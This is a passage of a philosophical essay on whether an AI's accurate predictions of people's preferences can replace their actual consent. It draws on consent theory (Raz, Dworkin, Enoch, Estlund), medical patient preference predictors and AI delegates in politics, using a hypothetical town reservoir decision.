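According to Wang, no study has shown that language models can recognize options as incommensurable, his term for options that are neither equal nor ranked. In a related experiment, described in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven downloadable language models to compare pairs of jokes, potential victims of a runaway car, cities and radioactive isotopes. They varied the wording of the questions and the order of the options.

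The models often contradicted themselves. In the car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all of their tests, Chawla and colleagues found that a single ranking with random errors could not explain such patterns. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the answers better, as if the model switched between sets of priorities.

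The models had to pick one option each time and could not answer that neither was better, so this isn't evidence that they recognize parity. Several models also seemed to use more than one ranking when comparing the populations of cities, a question with a correct answer. Different rankings can therefore reflect confusion about facts as well as competing values.

Researchers could test this more directly by letting a model answer that neither career is better, then raising the lawyer's salary and asking again. If the model recognized the raise as an improvement but still answered that neither career was better, it would not be treating them as equal. The researchers would then have to find out whether the model was only uncertain, perhaps by giving it more information about both careers and seeing whether its answer changed.

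## Predicted consent and actual consent

If an AI had enrolled Lena in a philosophy program without asking, it would have interfered only with her life. Flooding the valley means taking people's homes, and the council needs a right to do that. Suppose the council has improved its plan since the first forecast, with a smaller lake and generous compensation. It has not asked the 1,000 residents whether they agree, but the AI now correctly predicts that 930 of them would if asked.

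### Consent as an act

Someone who says "I wouldn't mind if you used my car" may only be describing her state of mind. The description can be true or false, and a friend who knows her well could give the same description. If she says "You may use my car", she changes what the listener is allowed to do. Her friend can't do that for her unless she has authorized him to.

The philosopher Joseph Raz called this kind of ability a normative power. Murphy (2025), in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise*, traces the term to a 1972 exchange in which Raz extended an idea from law. Many acts, such as moving house, change a person's legal position, but only some exercise a power. On Raz's account, an act exercises a power only if the law gives it its effect because people should be able to produce that effect when they want to. Signing a will qualifies because the law gives the signature its effect so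 that people can decide who inherits their property.

*Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* quotes Raz's 1986 definition. A person consents through behavior that she believes will change what someone else may or must do, will do so because she acts with that belief, and will be understood this way by observers. A resident who has never heard of the reservoir can't have consented in this sense, even if it is certain that she would agree.

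Some philosophers, whom *Permissive consent* calls mentalists, think that a suitable mental act is enough for consent, even if nobody communicates it. If they are right, an AI that could read minds might discover that a resident had silently given permission. But she would still have to perform the mental act, and the AI's forecast is about one she hasn't performed.

Murphy doubts that normative powers exist apart from social rules. Raz argued that promises bind people because it is desirable for them to be able to bind themselves, and Murphy objects that a power can be desirable without existing. A dean can suspend students if the university's rules allow it, even if a committee would do the job better. Murphy thinks promising also depends on a convention. If consent depends on one too, a town could in principle adopt a convention that treats the AI's forecast as permission. But a convention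 exists only where people generally accept it, so the council couldn't create one by announcing it.

### Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts

Political philosophers often appeal to agreements that nobody made. The best-known example is John Rawls's "original position". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes it as an imagined standpoint from which representatives of all the adults in a society agree on principles of justice. The representatives choose without knowing their own talents, tastes or convictions. Rawls argued that they would choose his two principles, which roughly require the greatest equal liberty for everyone and allow inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off.

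The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". He supposed that Rawls was right about what people would choose if they didn't know their place in society, and asked why that choice should matter to people who never agreed to it.

Dworkin imagines poker players who discover during a hand that the deck is one card short. One player wants to throw in the hand, but another refuses because he is about to win. The first can say that the second would have agreed before the game to a rule that such hands be thrown in. This is a way of saying that the rule is fair, and if the second player could show that it isn't, his hypothetical agreement would add nothing. Hypothetical agreement can draw attention to a good argument. It can also show that a deal would have been in someone's interest given what he knew at the time,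 but that doesn't justify imposing the deal on him once he knows more. If Dworkin would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday and learned on Tuesday that it was valuable, no court could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

The reservoir forecast avoids part of this objection, because it concerns what the residents would say today about the actual plan. Dworkin himself accepts that if a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, the fact that the man would agree to a transfusion helps to justify giving him one. He thinks the patient loses nothing by not being consulted, because his will already favored the treatment. The council could say the same about the 930 residents, but unlike the doctor, it can ask them.

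### Sovereignty and non-alienation

Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) explains why appeals to hypothetical consent are puzzling. Consent normally has an effect only when someone actually gives it. Hypothetical consent can also seem redundant. If a patient would agree to a transfusion because she wants to live, her wish to live already seems to be a reason to treat her.

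Yet hypothetical consent seems to matter. Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would benefit equally from a transfusion. One would agree to it, and the other, a Christian Scientist, would refuse on religious grounds. Neither has said anything, but Enoch is sure there is a moral difference between treating the two. He also denies that hypothetical consent is always redundant. A patient might agree because she fears death, trusts doctors or wants to finish a philosophy paper, but the doctor may need to know only that she would agree.

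Enoch then considers a patient who would refuse because he is afraid of needles. The table gives his judgments about treating such patients.

| Reason for refusing | Patient is awake and refuses | Patient is unconscious but would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of needles | Unsure, but less troubling | Permissible |
| Religious commitment | Unsure, but more troubling | Unsure, and still troubling |

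Both unconscious patients would say no, but Enoch judges the cases differently because the Christian Scientist identifies with her refusal, while the other patient may see his fear as something to overcome. A predictor would therefore need to know how deeply people hold the views behind their answers, as well as what they would say. Even that might not settle every case. Enoch is unsure what a doctor should do for an unconscious believer who, if awake, would give in to temptation and ask for the blood. An AI could predict the request and identify the religious commitment, but somebody would have to decide which to follow.

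Other cases have little to do with deep commitments. Enoch imagines that his daughter, who worries about his health, won't pass him the salt at dinner even after he insists. She still offends against his autonomy, because what he eats is his decision.

Enoch concludes that autonomy involves both non-alienation, which means living by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty, which means having the final say. Hypothetical consent can sometimes serve non-alienation but not sovereignty, which requires others to respect the decision a person actually makes.

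A perfect predictor could serve non-alienation better than an election, because it could tell the council which residents see the valley as part of who they are and which merely dislike change. But it could not give any of them the final say. Enoch accepts that matching everyone's deep commitments would count in a government's favor, but he thinks a dictatorship that achieved this would still be a dictatorship.

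He leaves open whether sovereignty matters in itself or only because it usually goes together with non-alienation. If people need the final say only to live by their values, a perfect predictor would remove most of the reason for giving it to them.

### When refusing is wrong

In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, Estlund (2005) proposes that authority sometimes needs no actual consent. He begins by observing that most people think consent obtained by threats has no force, but they let a refusal stand no matter how bad the reasons for it are. He suggests that a refusal can also lack force if it is wrong.

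In Estlund's example, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. Joe refuses. If every refusal blocked authority, Joe could escape a duty to obey by behaving badly. Estlund thinks Joe has the duty despite refusing, even if the attendant makes a small mistake, such as sending him for bandages when it would be wiser to look for fresh water. Estlund calls the basis of this duty normative consent.

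On this theory, it also doesn't matter whether the person had a chance to refuse. Estlund argues that if her refusal would have had no effect, giving her the chance would not have changed her duties. The council might therefore have authority without asking anyone. But the AI's forecast of whether residents would refuse wouldn't establish that authority, because normative consent depends on whether refusing would be wrong.

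Estlund accepts that some wrongful refusals still count. If a man has often borrowed a friend's car and won't lend her his own, he may be acting wrongly, but she still may not take it. A wrongful refusal also never permits sex. In a later chapter, *Normative Consent and Authority*, Estlund suggests that people may have a stronger interest in preventing interference with their bodies and property than in avoiding duties to obey. The theory might then support a duty to pay a water tax but not a right to take the house of someone who unreasonably refuses to leave. He acknowledges that he hasn't explained where this line falls or why.

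In the chapter, Estlund also suggests that predictions based on someone's actual attitudes may matter morally. Suppose a musician in a coma has a disease in his left hand. Surgery would end his saxophone career, but without it the disease would spread and leave him unable to sing. Estlund thinks the musician's own beliefs and desires may matter because they bring him close to choosing one of these outcomes. What any rational or moral person would choose might reveal nothing about his will. The reservoir forecast uses the residents' actual attitudes, so it has at least this connection to their wills.

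### What 930 predicted agreements permit

The total of 930 hides whose agreement the council needs. Suppose the forecast breaks down as follows.

| | Would agree | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the valley | 9 | 31 |
| Adults elsewhere in town | 921 | 39 |

The 921 supporters outside the valley can agree to share the cost of the reservoir, but only the forty adults in the valley can consent to losing their homes, and the AI predicts that 31 of them would refuse. The council has neither actual nor predicted consent from those 31. A perfect forecast even weakens the council's position, because it can no longer claim that it didn't know they would object.

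A real vote of 930 to 70 wouldn't show that the 31 had consented either. But it might give the council authority, because the town accepts voting as a fair way to settle disagreements and the 31 could vote and campaign on the same terms as everyone else. On Estlund's theory, the 31 might be wrong to reject such a procedure, though it would still be uncertain whether this gave the council a right to their property. A forecast of votes has no similar authority unless the town has also accepted forecasting as a way to make decisions.

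The council's argument is strongest for the nine valley residents who would agree. If the council starts clearing their land without asking, it does only what each of them would have allowed.

### What is wrong with not asking

The most obvious reason to ask people is that predictions can be wrong. If 2% of the 930 predicted agreements were mistaken, the council would treat about 19 people as having agreed to something they would have refused. This risk probably explains much of the unease about acting on predictions, but perfectly accurate predictions would remove the risk.

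Loss of control is a separate complaint, and it applies even if the forecast is perfect. A perfect forecast gives the nine residents a kind of influence, since the AI would have reported a refusal from anyone inclined to refuse. But the result depends on their attitudes rather than on anything they do. Suppose Enoch's daughter could always foresee when he would ask for salt and passed it before he spoke. Whether he had the final say would depend on whether she would stop if he told her to. Similarly, the council could announce its plan and promise not to clear the land of anyone who objected. If the forecast was right, none of the nine would object, but each would be able to. If the council clears the land first and tells them afterwards, they can't stop it by objecting.

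Failing to ask can also be disrespectful. Enoch mentions a case from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil in which someone would gladly lend a colleague a book if asked, but would resent the colleague taking it without asking. The AI might likewise predict that all nine residents would agree to the flooding, but that seven would resent it if the council went ahead without asking. Even a council that cared only about predicted wishes would then have a reason to ask.

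How disrespectful it is not to ask depends partly on custom and on the stakes. Few people would object if a stranger gently touched their shoulder to wake them at a train's last stop. If a town's residents came to see forecasts as a considerate way to save everyone time, they might not feel insulted when the council used forecasts instead of asking. So the complaint that not asking is disrespectful can still apply when forecasts are perfectly accurate, but it might no longer apply if attitudes changed.

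Finally, asking someone gives her a chance to change her mind. An AI can account for this by predicting what she would say after thinking it over, but she may not hold that view yet. Suppose one of the nine, Ines, opposes the plan today and would support it only after three months of talking to her neighbors. If the council acts on the prediction tonight, it acts against her current view. This resembles the $100 painting, because Ines would agree only in circumstances that don't yet exist. The objection is much weaker for a resident who would say yes immediately.

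Someone who cares only about results may think these losses are too small to justify a delay. That could be right in an emergency, when nobody has time to ask. But the council could visit nine households in an afternoon, which would add little to the time needed to build a dam.

### Consenting once to a model

A town could try to combine the speed of prediction with the authority of consent by asking each resident once whether a model may answer for them from now on. People already delegate decisions this way. In Enoch's example, someone who accepts an arbitrator gives her the power to create duties for him. A resident could give a voting agent similar authority, just as Tomas could have authorized his copy. The model's answers would then rest on a decision the resident had actually made.

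The conditions in which she made it would matter. Enoch (2020) points out in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that a robber doesn't gain a right to a wallet when the victim hands it over, even enthusiastically. If the council supplied water only to people who accepted the model, their acceptance would carry little authority. The council also couldn't rely on a notice saying that everyone who stays in town accepts the model. Raz thought visitors could consent to a park's rules by entering it, provided they believed that entering had this effect. But people can easily stay out of a park, whereas they may lose their jobs and friends if they move out of a town.

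It can also be unclear how much a person has delegated. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, discuss a voice actor who lets a company use his recordings for audiobooks. The system that produces the audiobooks could later produce political endorsements in his voice. Under European data protection law, an organization that relies on consent to use someone's data for several purposes needs consent for each one, although the law also allows some uses without consent. A resident who lets a model answer for her on "town business" might likewise be thinking of library hours, not the loss of forty homes. The AI could predict whether she would have included the reservoir, but the council would then be relying on another permission she hadn't given.

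The town could list the subjects on which the model may answer for residents and exclude others, such as giving up a home. Narrow limits would make the delegation easier to understand but leave more questions for residents to answer themselves.

Residents would also need to be able to withdraw. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that removing one person's influence from a trained model is very hard. Ending a delegation should be easier, because the council only has to stop counting the model's answers for that person. But she can't withdraw in time unless she knows what is about to be approved on her behalf.

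A perfect predictor could also help the council act before someone withdraws consent. Suppose the AI predicts that Rosa will withdraw her delegation on Thursday after reading about the valley, so the council makes the decision on Wednesday. Her delegation is still in force, but the council is using it to avoid her judgment. If a predicted yes doesn't count as permission, a predicted withdrawal doesn't end her delegation either, but it is still a good reason to ask her before acting.

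A system that acted for residents would have to recognize such limits. *Consent as Continuing Governance* (2026) describes a test of whether AI models recognize them when someone wants to use a person's likeness. The test distinguishes explicit refusal, permission for a different use, withdrawn permission, and permission that someone only claims to have. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that models following a stated rule would wrongly approve the fewest requests when the refusal was explicit.

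Some residents will refuse to delegate. If 880 accept the model and 120 don't, the 880 can't authorize it to answer for the 120, but the council can ask the 120 to vote and combine their ballots with the model's answers for everyone else. The council might reply, following Estlund, that the 120 are wrong to refuse and that their refusal therefore has no effect. This reply would be plausible if the dam were about to fail and only the AI could organize an evacuation in time, but it is much less plausible when the town can hold a ballot.

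Some of the 120 might also object to living under decisions that their neighbors have left to a machine. Letting them vote separately wouldn't resolve this objection. But voters already live with the choices of people who follow a party's recommendations with little thought, so the objectors would need to explain why relying on a model is worse.

People not yet born cannot accept or refuse the model, although the reservoir may affect them for a century. Predicting their answers raises a further problem, because the council's decision could affect who is born and what they value. Children may grow up to love the lake if the council builds the reservoir, or the valley's farms if it doesn't, so the council could expect later approval either way.

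This objection also applies to elections, which don't consult future people either. Estlund's theory might apply to future people, since it doesn't require anyone to have had a chance to consent, but the council would have to show that they would be wrong to refuse. The town could also end every delegation after a few years and ask residents to decide for themselves at eighteen. They could then reject the model for future decisions, but might not be able to undo the flooding of the valley.

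## Medical decisions made from predicted preferences

A doctor can't ask an unconscious patient what treatment they want. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults lacked the capacity to make a key decision when it was due. The share is higher at the end of life. In an article by Stacey Kusterbeck, the bioethicist David Wendler estimates that someone other than the patient makes more than 75% of end-of-life decisions. Medicine therefore has long experience acting on predictions of what a patient would choose, and researchers are now trying to make those predictions with AI.

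### The order of precedence

A patient who has the capacity to decide makes the decision herself. If she has lost that capacity, her doctors look for an advance directive, a document in which she stated her wishes or named someone to decide for her. If she has no directive, or it doesn't cover the situation, a surrogate, usually a close relative, decides. Under the substituted judgment standard, the surrogate should make the decision the patient would have made if she were competent (Broström and Johansson, 2007, *Is Hypothetical Consent a Substitute for Actual Consent?*). If nobody knows enough about her to judge what she would have decided, the surrogate chooses what would benefit her most.

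At each step, the doctors need information about what the patient wants, and someone needs the authority to decide.

| Who or what guides the decision | Information about her wishes | Source of authority |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | What she says now | Her own consent |
| An advance directive | What she decided earlier | Her earlier decision |
| A surrogate she named | The surrogate's prediction | Her choice of surrogate |
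| Her next of kin | The relative's prediction | The law |

Wendler estimates that only about 20% of people have named a surrogate, so a surrogate's authority usually comes from the law. A neighbor who could predict a patient's choices better than her brother could would still have no right to decide for her.

Funer and Hempeler give two reasons for putting a directive ahead of a prediction. The directive is better evidence, because it records a preference the patient actually formed. It is also an act, and here they quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who called directives "performative, not merely evidentiary".

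These reasons can conflict. Suppose Walter signed a directive ten years ago refusing a ventilator, and an AI trained on his recent messages calculates an 80% chance that he would accept one today. If the directive were only evidence of what he wants, his doctors should follow whichever source was more likely to be right, and that might be the AI. If it is also a decision, it stands until Walter revokes it, just as a signed will stands even if the dead man's letters suggest he was having doubts. Many people would still hesitate to let Walter die because of an old form. A pattern that only an AI can detect in his messages is not a new decision, though a recent message saying that he had changed his mind might count as one.

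### How well relatives predict

In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and Wendler published a systematic review of 16 studies of surrogates, which they describe in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* Patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in imagined situations, and their surrogates separately guessed their answers. In one study, people imagined that a stroke had left them in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. According to Funer and Hempeler, the surrogates guessed wrong about a third of the time.

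Surrogates may be less accurate in the cases where doctors need them most. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) write that surrogates are only slightly more accurate than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best. Their overall accuracy may be higher because most people would give the same answer in some scenarios, and a relative can guess it without knowing much about the patient.

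Patients' own earlier statements are also an imperfect guide. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that most people's wishes about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. A wife who remembers exactly what her husband said five years ago may be wrong about what he would say now.

### Two designs for a preference predictor

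In 2014 Wendler and Annette Rid proposed a Patient Preference Predictor based on data about the whole population. Researchers would survey many people about their age, education, religion, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would want.

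Funer and Hempeler explain that Rid and Wendler described three ways to use the prediction. Doctors and relatives could just discuss it, follow it as a weak default unless the surrogate objected, or follow it as a strong default unless they had a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values. The same prediction would have much more influence as a strong default than as a topic for discussion, so its accuracy alone can't determine which use is right.

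Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalized version in 2024. They would fine-tune a language model on material by or about one patient, such as her emails, blog posts, medical records and recorded conversations with doctors. She could also answer questions about imagined treatments or play games that require her to trade one value against another. Her doctors could then query the resulting digital twin about the decision at hand. It would predict which treatment she would prefer, how strongly, and how much she would want her family involved.

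Their main example is S, a 26-year-old woman who is in a persistent vegetative state after her heart stopped. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would want. The population predictor might indicate that most young women like S would not want doctors to continue tube feeding, while the personalized predictor might find signs in her writing that she would want it.

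### A test on 1,811 people

Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues built the first working prototype and published the results in NEJM AI as *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of health and aging to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic facts, another on information that medical records are likely to contain, and a third on richer information about individual preferences. None of the three was a language model trained on the person's own words.

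All three models predicted participants' answers better than the participants' partners did. The highest average accuracy was 70.6%, measured by repeatedly training a model on four-fifths of the data and testing it on the rest. If surrogates are right for 667 of every 1,000 patients and a model is right for 706, the model is right for 39 more patients and still wrong for 294.

As with the survey twins, the baseline for this score is the accuracy of giving everyone the most common answer, which would be 65% if 65% of participants wanted resuscitation. Accuracy also counts every error equally, although reviving someone who wanted to die is a very different mistake from letting someone die who wanted to live.

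Earp and colleagues expect a language model to do better. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they cite the twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews, and say that accuracy of about 85% on medical choices would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% in Park's study was normalized accuracy, which is the twins' match rate divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers. Participants repeated only about 80% of their answers, so the twins matched roughly 68% outright (0.85 × 0.80). The surrogates' two-thirds is also a rate of outright matches. Survey questions and treatment choices are too different for a direct comparison, but the twins' 85% is not evidence that they are much more accurate than relatives.

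When Earp and colleagues wrote their paper, they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their design. One of them, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors.

### The wrong kind of evidence

Critics of the population predictor argued that a decision about S should depend on her own values, and that other young women's answers are the wrong kind of evidence, even if they match hers. Earp and colleagues designed the personalized version partly to meet this objection.

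Critics raised new objections to the use of personal data, because people often present a flattering version of themselves on social media or keep quiet for fear of being judged. Earp and colleagues reply that a predictor could use interviews, questionnaires and medical records instead, and that patients should say in advance which sources they want it to use. They add that people planning their future care also try to make a good impression, for example by emphasizing religion or family over personal freedom.

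Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a patient's messages show what she would want, her family and doctors should read the messages themselves. They can see whether she was joking, whom she was writing to and how long ago, all of which fine-tuning can remove. If the messages don't show what she would want, the model will fall back on patterns it learned from other people. For example, it might associate ordering Chinese food and watching horror films with refusing life support, and present its guess in the patient's own style. Marchegiani would rather have an AI search the patient's records and quote relevant passages for the family and doctors to weigh.

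The search tool seems better when a few clear statements exist. But a patient may also have left thousands of small clues that mean little individually. A close friend can form a sound impression from such clues without being able to say which ones mattered, and a much more capable AI might do this better than any friend. The family would then have to trust a conclusion they couldn't check by reading the quotations.

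### Understanding the patient's reasons

Starke and Jox had argued, before publishing their prototype, that respecting a patient means understanding and applying the reasoning behind her preferences, and that this requires a shared history with her. Earp and colleagues answer with the example of a grandfather who would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery. His family can respect this wish without knowing why he holds it. Earp and colleagues also point out that nobody disqualifies a relative who accurately reports what a patient said but can't explain it. And a language model could at least point to possible reasons, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live in a certain condition.

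This reply works well when the patient's wish clearly covers the situation, but less well when something has changed. Suppose the grandfather would refuse treatment only because he thinks it would bankrupt his family, and his family then learns that his insurance will pay. Someone who knows only that he would refuse will make the wrong choice. A predictor could still get the right answer if it captured how his choice depended on the cost, even if it understood nothing.

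The bioethicist Ben Schwan asked whether a predictor should aim at the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues favor the patient's values. Like Enoch, they would, for example, give an unconscious patient an intravenous drug despite his fear of needles. Bioethics Today's *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* describes a related view held by the philosopher Daniel Brudney. Two patients might both refuse a transfusion if they could, but Brudney thinks the prediction could be nearly decisive for one and matter little for the other, depending on how authentic each patient's choice would be.

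### Checking a prediction about someone who can't answer

Nobody can check a prediction of an unconscious patient's preferences by asking her. If her doctors withhold treatment and she dies, nobody can ask her later either. If she recovers, her answer may reflect how the illness changed her rather than what she would have said before it.

Earp and colleagues accept this but say it applies equally to predictions by relatives. They propose comparing methods on people who can still answer questions about imagined situations, and seeing which method predicts their answers best. Researchers could also study patients who are close to losing capacity, and question them again if they recover.

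Such tests could show that a predictor matches people's answers more often than their relatives do. But Earp and colleagues want it to follow a patient's values even when the patient's own answer would not. If the predictor recommends the drug and the patient who fears needles says no, a test based on matching answers will count that as an error, although by their standard the predictor is right. To test the predictor by that standard, someone would first have to decide which of the patient's answers reflect his values.

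### Families and doctors

A predictor could also change how families make these decisions. A daughter who believes her father would want to stop treatment might feel unable to say so after a computer has reported a 78% chance that he would want to continue. Earp and colleagues reply that doctors already expect relatives to give reasons, and that disagreeing with the predictor could help a relative notice that she is following her own wishes instead of the patient's. They would let families decline to use the predictor unless the patient had asked for it, and would leave responsibility for the decision with people.

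Earp and colleagues (2026) quote an anonymous reviewer's objection that relatives may feel obliged to use a preference predictor even if it is optional, and that its influence could spread in ways that are hard to measure. They agree that this could happen and recommend small trials to look for such pressure. They also report a survey in which German anesthesiologists and internists were hesitant about preference predictors. The doctors worried about predictions nobody could explain and about losing sight of the individual patient, though they also saw possible gains in objectivity and time.

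### Whether substituted judgment respects autonomy

Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, rejects a premise of most of these arguments, that choosing as the patient would have chosen respects her autonomy. He thinks autonomy concerns decisions people make for themselves, so giving a patient the treatment she would have preferred doesn't respect her autonomy.

In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (2025), Earp and colleagues set out and reply to an argument by Annoni. He argues that if a doctor can respect an unconscious patient's autonomy by acting on her presumed values, the doctor can do the same for a patient who is awake. The doctor could then secretly give her a placebo if he had good reason to think she would prefer it. Since that would be wrong, Annoni concludes that respecting autonomy can't mean acting on presumed values.

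Earp and colleagues answer that respect requires different things in different circumstances. A competent patient's choices have clear priority, and deceiving her undermines them. When she can no longer choose, her doctors can still respect the autonomy she once had by following the values she held then. Their view has the same core idea as the "endorsed life" approach of Phillips and Wendler (2014), which Annoni uses as his example of substituted judgment. They also argue that Annoni's standard would rule out practices most bioethicists accept, including advance directives, renewed prescriptions, broad consent to future research and emergency treatment of unconscious patients.

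Three of those four practices depend on something the patient did, such as signing a form or agreeing to the original prescription. Only emergency treatment can go ahead without an earlier decision from the patient, so it most resembles acting on a prediction. It is also justified because it usually saves the patient's life.

In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, his summary of the argument, Annoni defends preference predictors as a way to honor a patient's identity and relieve her relatives of some of the burden of deciding. If he is right, a prediction can help people treat a patient well but never has the authority of her own decision. Earp and colleagues give predictions more authority than that, but only when the patient can't decide.

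### What patients and relatives want

Patients seem fairly open to the idea. Funer and Hempeler cite a 2016 survey by Wendler and colleagues as evidence that many would endorse using the population predictor. According to Earp and colleagues, only 21.8% of patients still put their family's involvement first after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. They wrote in 2024 that there was no evidence yet on whether patients would want the personalized version.

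Relatives may want to keep control. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) reports that surrogates like the idea of a predictor but think its use should be up to them.

Patients can also have preferences about how their wishes are predicted. Someone might accept a prediction based on her conversations with her doctor but hate the idea of a computer searching her old posts. If a hospital searched those posts and predicted her wishes correctly, she would get the right treatment by a method she rejected. Earp and colleagues would therefore ask people in advance whether they want a predictor, what data it may use and how much weight it should have against their relatives' opinions. A patient who answered these questions would be delegating part of the decision to the predictor and giving it some authority.

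### Approving predictions in advance

A patient could go further and approve the actual predictions. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested using the personalized predictor to fill in a draft advance directive while the patient can still read it. She could correct the answers, perhaps with her family, and sign the result. Her doctors would then be following a decision she had made.

Funer and Hempeler favor uses of this kind. They describe a "resuscitation decision algorithm" that gives a person the percentage of people like her who would choose resuscitation if the chance of surviving to leave the hospital were above 30%. She can then consider whether she agrees, so the prediction can be useful even if it is wrong about her.

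Most people never complete an advance directive, despite decades of campaigns, and many directives are too vague to help. Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning (discussing and recording wishes about future treatment) influences end-of-life decisions. A draft written for one person might be easier to finish and more specific than a blank form.

But a person can sign an AI's draft without thinking about it. In the choice-blindness experiments, many people accepted and even defended opinions they had never expressed. Funer and Hempeler warn that AI could nudge people toward particular choices or oversimplify difficult ones. A doctor could go through the draft with the patient and ask her to explain a few of the answers, or the software could leave the most important questions blank. Either would take more of the patient's time, which the draft was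 meant to save.

### People who can answer

Medicine uses predicted preferences because some patients can't be asked, but the claim that a value model makes human judgment redundant is about people who can. Medical practice conflicts with that claim, because it puts a patient's own decision ahead of anyone's prediction of it. A surgeon may not skip asking a conscious patient because her husband, or a machine, could answer for her. If a patient is unconscious and the operation can safely wait until she wakes up, the same order of precedence is a reason to wait.

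Better predictors might weaken this rule. *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023) asks whether they could lead doctors to overrule competent patients too, although its author doesn't recommend this. For example, if doctors may set aside an unconscious patient's fear of needles because it conflicts with his values, someone could argue that they should also set it aside when he is awake and refusing. Earp and colleagues avoid this conclusion by giving a competent patient's choices priority over predictions, however accurate.

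Doctors know far more medicine than most of their patients, but they still have to explain the risks and benefits and let the patient choose. By the same standard, an AI that understood the reservoir better than any resident would have to explain it to them. A defender of redundancy could reply that everyone lacks capacity compared with a superintelligence. That comparison would be stronger for a decision so complicated that nobody could grasp its main consequences even after a good explanation.

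Moving from one patient to a whole town adds another difficulty, because a patient bears most of the consequences of her own treatment, while most residents who favor flooding the valley would keep their homes.

The medical model could still apply to parts of the town's decision. If three of the 1,000 adults were in comas on the day of the vote, the town might let a predictor or their relatives answer for them while the other 997 voted. If the dam began to fail at night, the AI might have to act before it could ask anyone. The residents could prepare for this as patients do, by deciding beforehand which gates the AI may open and whose land it may flood.

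## AI stand-ins in politics and the dispute over handing over decisions

Hospital preference predictors are meant for patients who can't speak, while AI stand-ins in politics would mostly represent people who can vote but lack the time to study every question. Researchers have built software agents to represent such people, and campaign strategists are considering simulated voters. In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about how much decision-making people should ever hand over.

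### An agent for every citizen

A candidate's program may contain dozens of proposals, and voters can't accept some and reject others. In 2018, César Hidalgo introduced the idea of "augmented democracy", in which each citizen would train a personal software agent that could give her views on individual proposals and might one day vote on them for her.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* tested whether language models could make the necessary predictions. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers visited a website that showed them pairs of proposals from the programs of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and asked which they preferred. The data cover 267 people, 67 proposals and 8,719 choices. The researchers fine-tuned six models on the choices of half the participants. The models then predicted the other half's choices from facts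 such as each person's age, education, location and political orientation.

The best model, Llama 2, was right 76.7% of the time, and three others scored between 69% and 71%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers also tried a rule that assumes people always prefer the proposals of the candidate who shares their political orientation. For left-wing participants' choices of Lula's proposals, the rule was right 71% of the time, while every model was right at least 80% of the time. The models also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same program, which the rule can't predict.

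All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for college-educated people than for others. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones might do better. But all six based their predictions on a short description of each person, so they would have made the same predictions for two participants with the same description. An agent meant to represent one citizen would need more information about her.

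### Filling in for absent participants

The researchers also used predictions to replace missing participants. They calculated each proposal's win rate, the share of its pairings in which people chose it, and checked how well random samples reproduced the win rates of all 267 participants. A sample of 5%, or about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding a model's predictions for about 50 of the absent people raised this to roughly 75%. With a sample of 25%, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points.

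The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) also reports that artificial delegates produced results in line with full turnout and rarely changed which outcome won.

In the Brazilian test, however, the researchers chose the absent participants at random. People who stay home on election day may differ from people who vote. Suppose 610 residents of the reservoir town vote and 390 don't, and a model learns only from the voters. If the facts it has don't distinguish the two groups, it will predict the same split among nonvoters as among voters.

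| | For flooding | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The 610 voters | 290 | 320 |
| The 390 nonvoters, actual views | 250 | 140 |
| The 390 nonvoters, as predicted | 185 | 205 |
| Whole town, actual views | 540 | 460 |
| Whole town, with predictions | 475 | 525 |

The completed count only repeats the voters' result on a larger scale, though it appears to include everyone. A perfect value model would avoid this mistake, but a present-day model could do so only with information about the people who didn't take part.

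### Agents that deliberate

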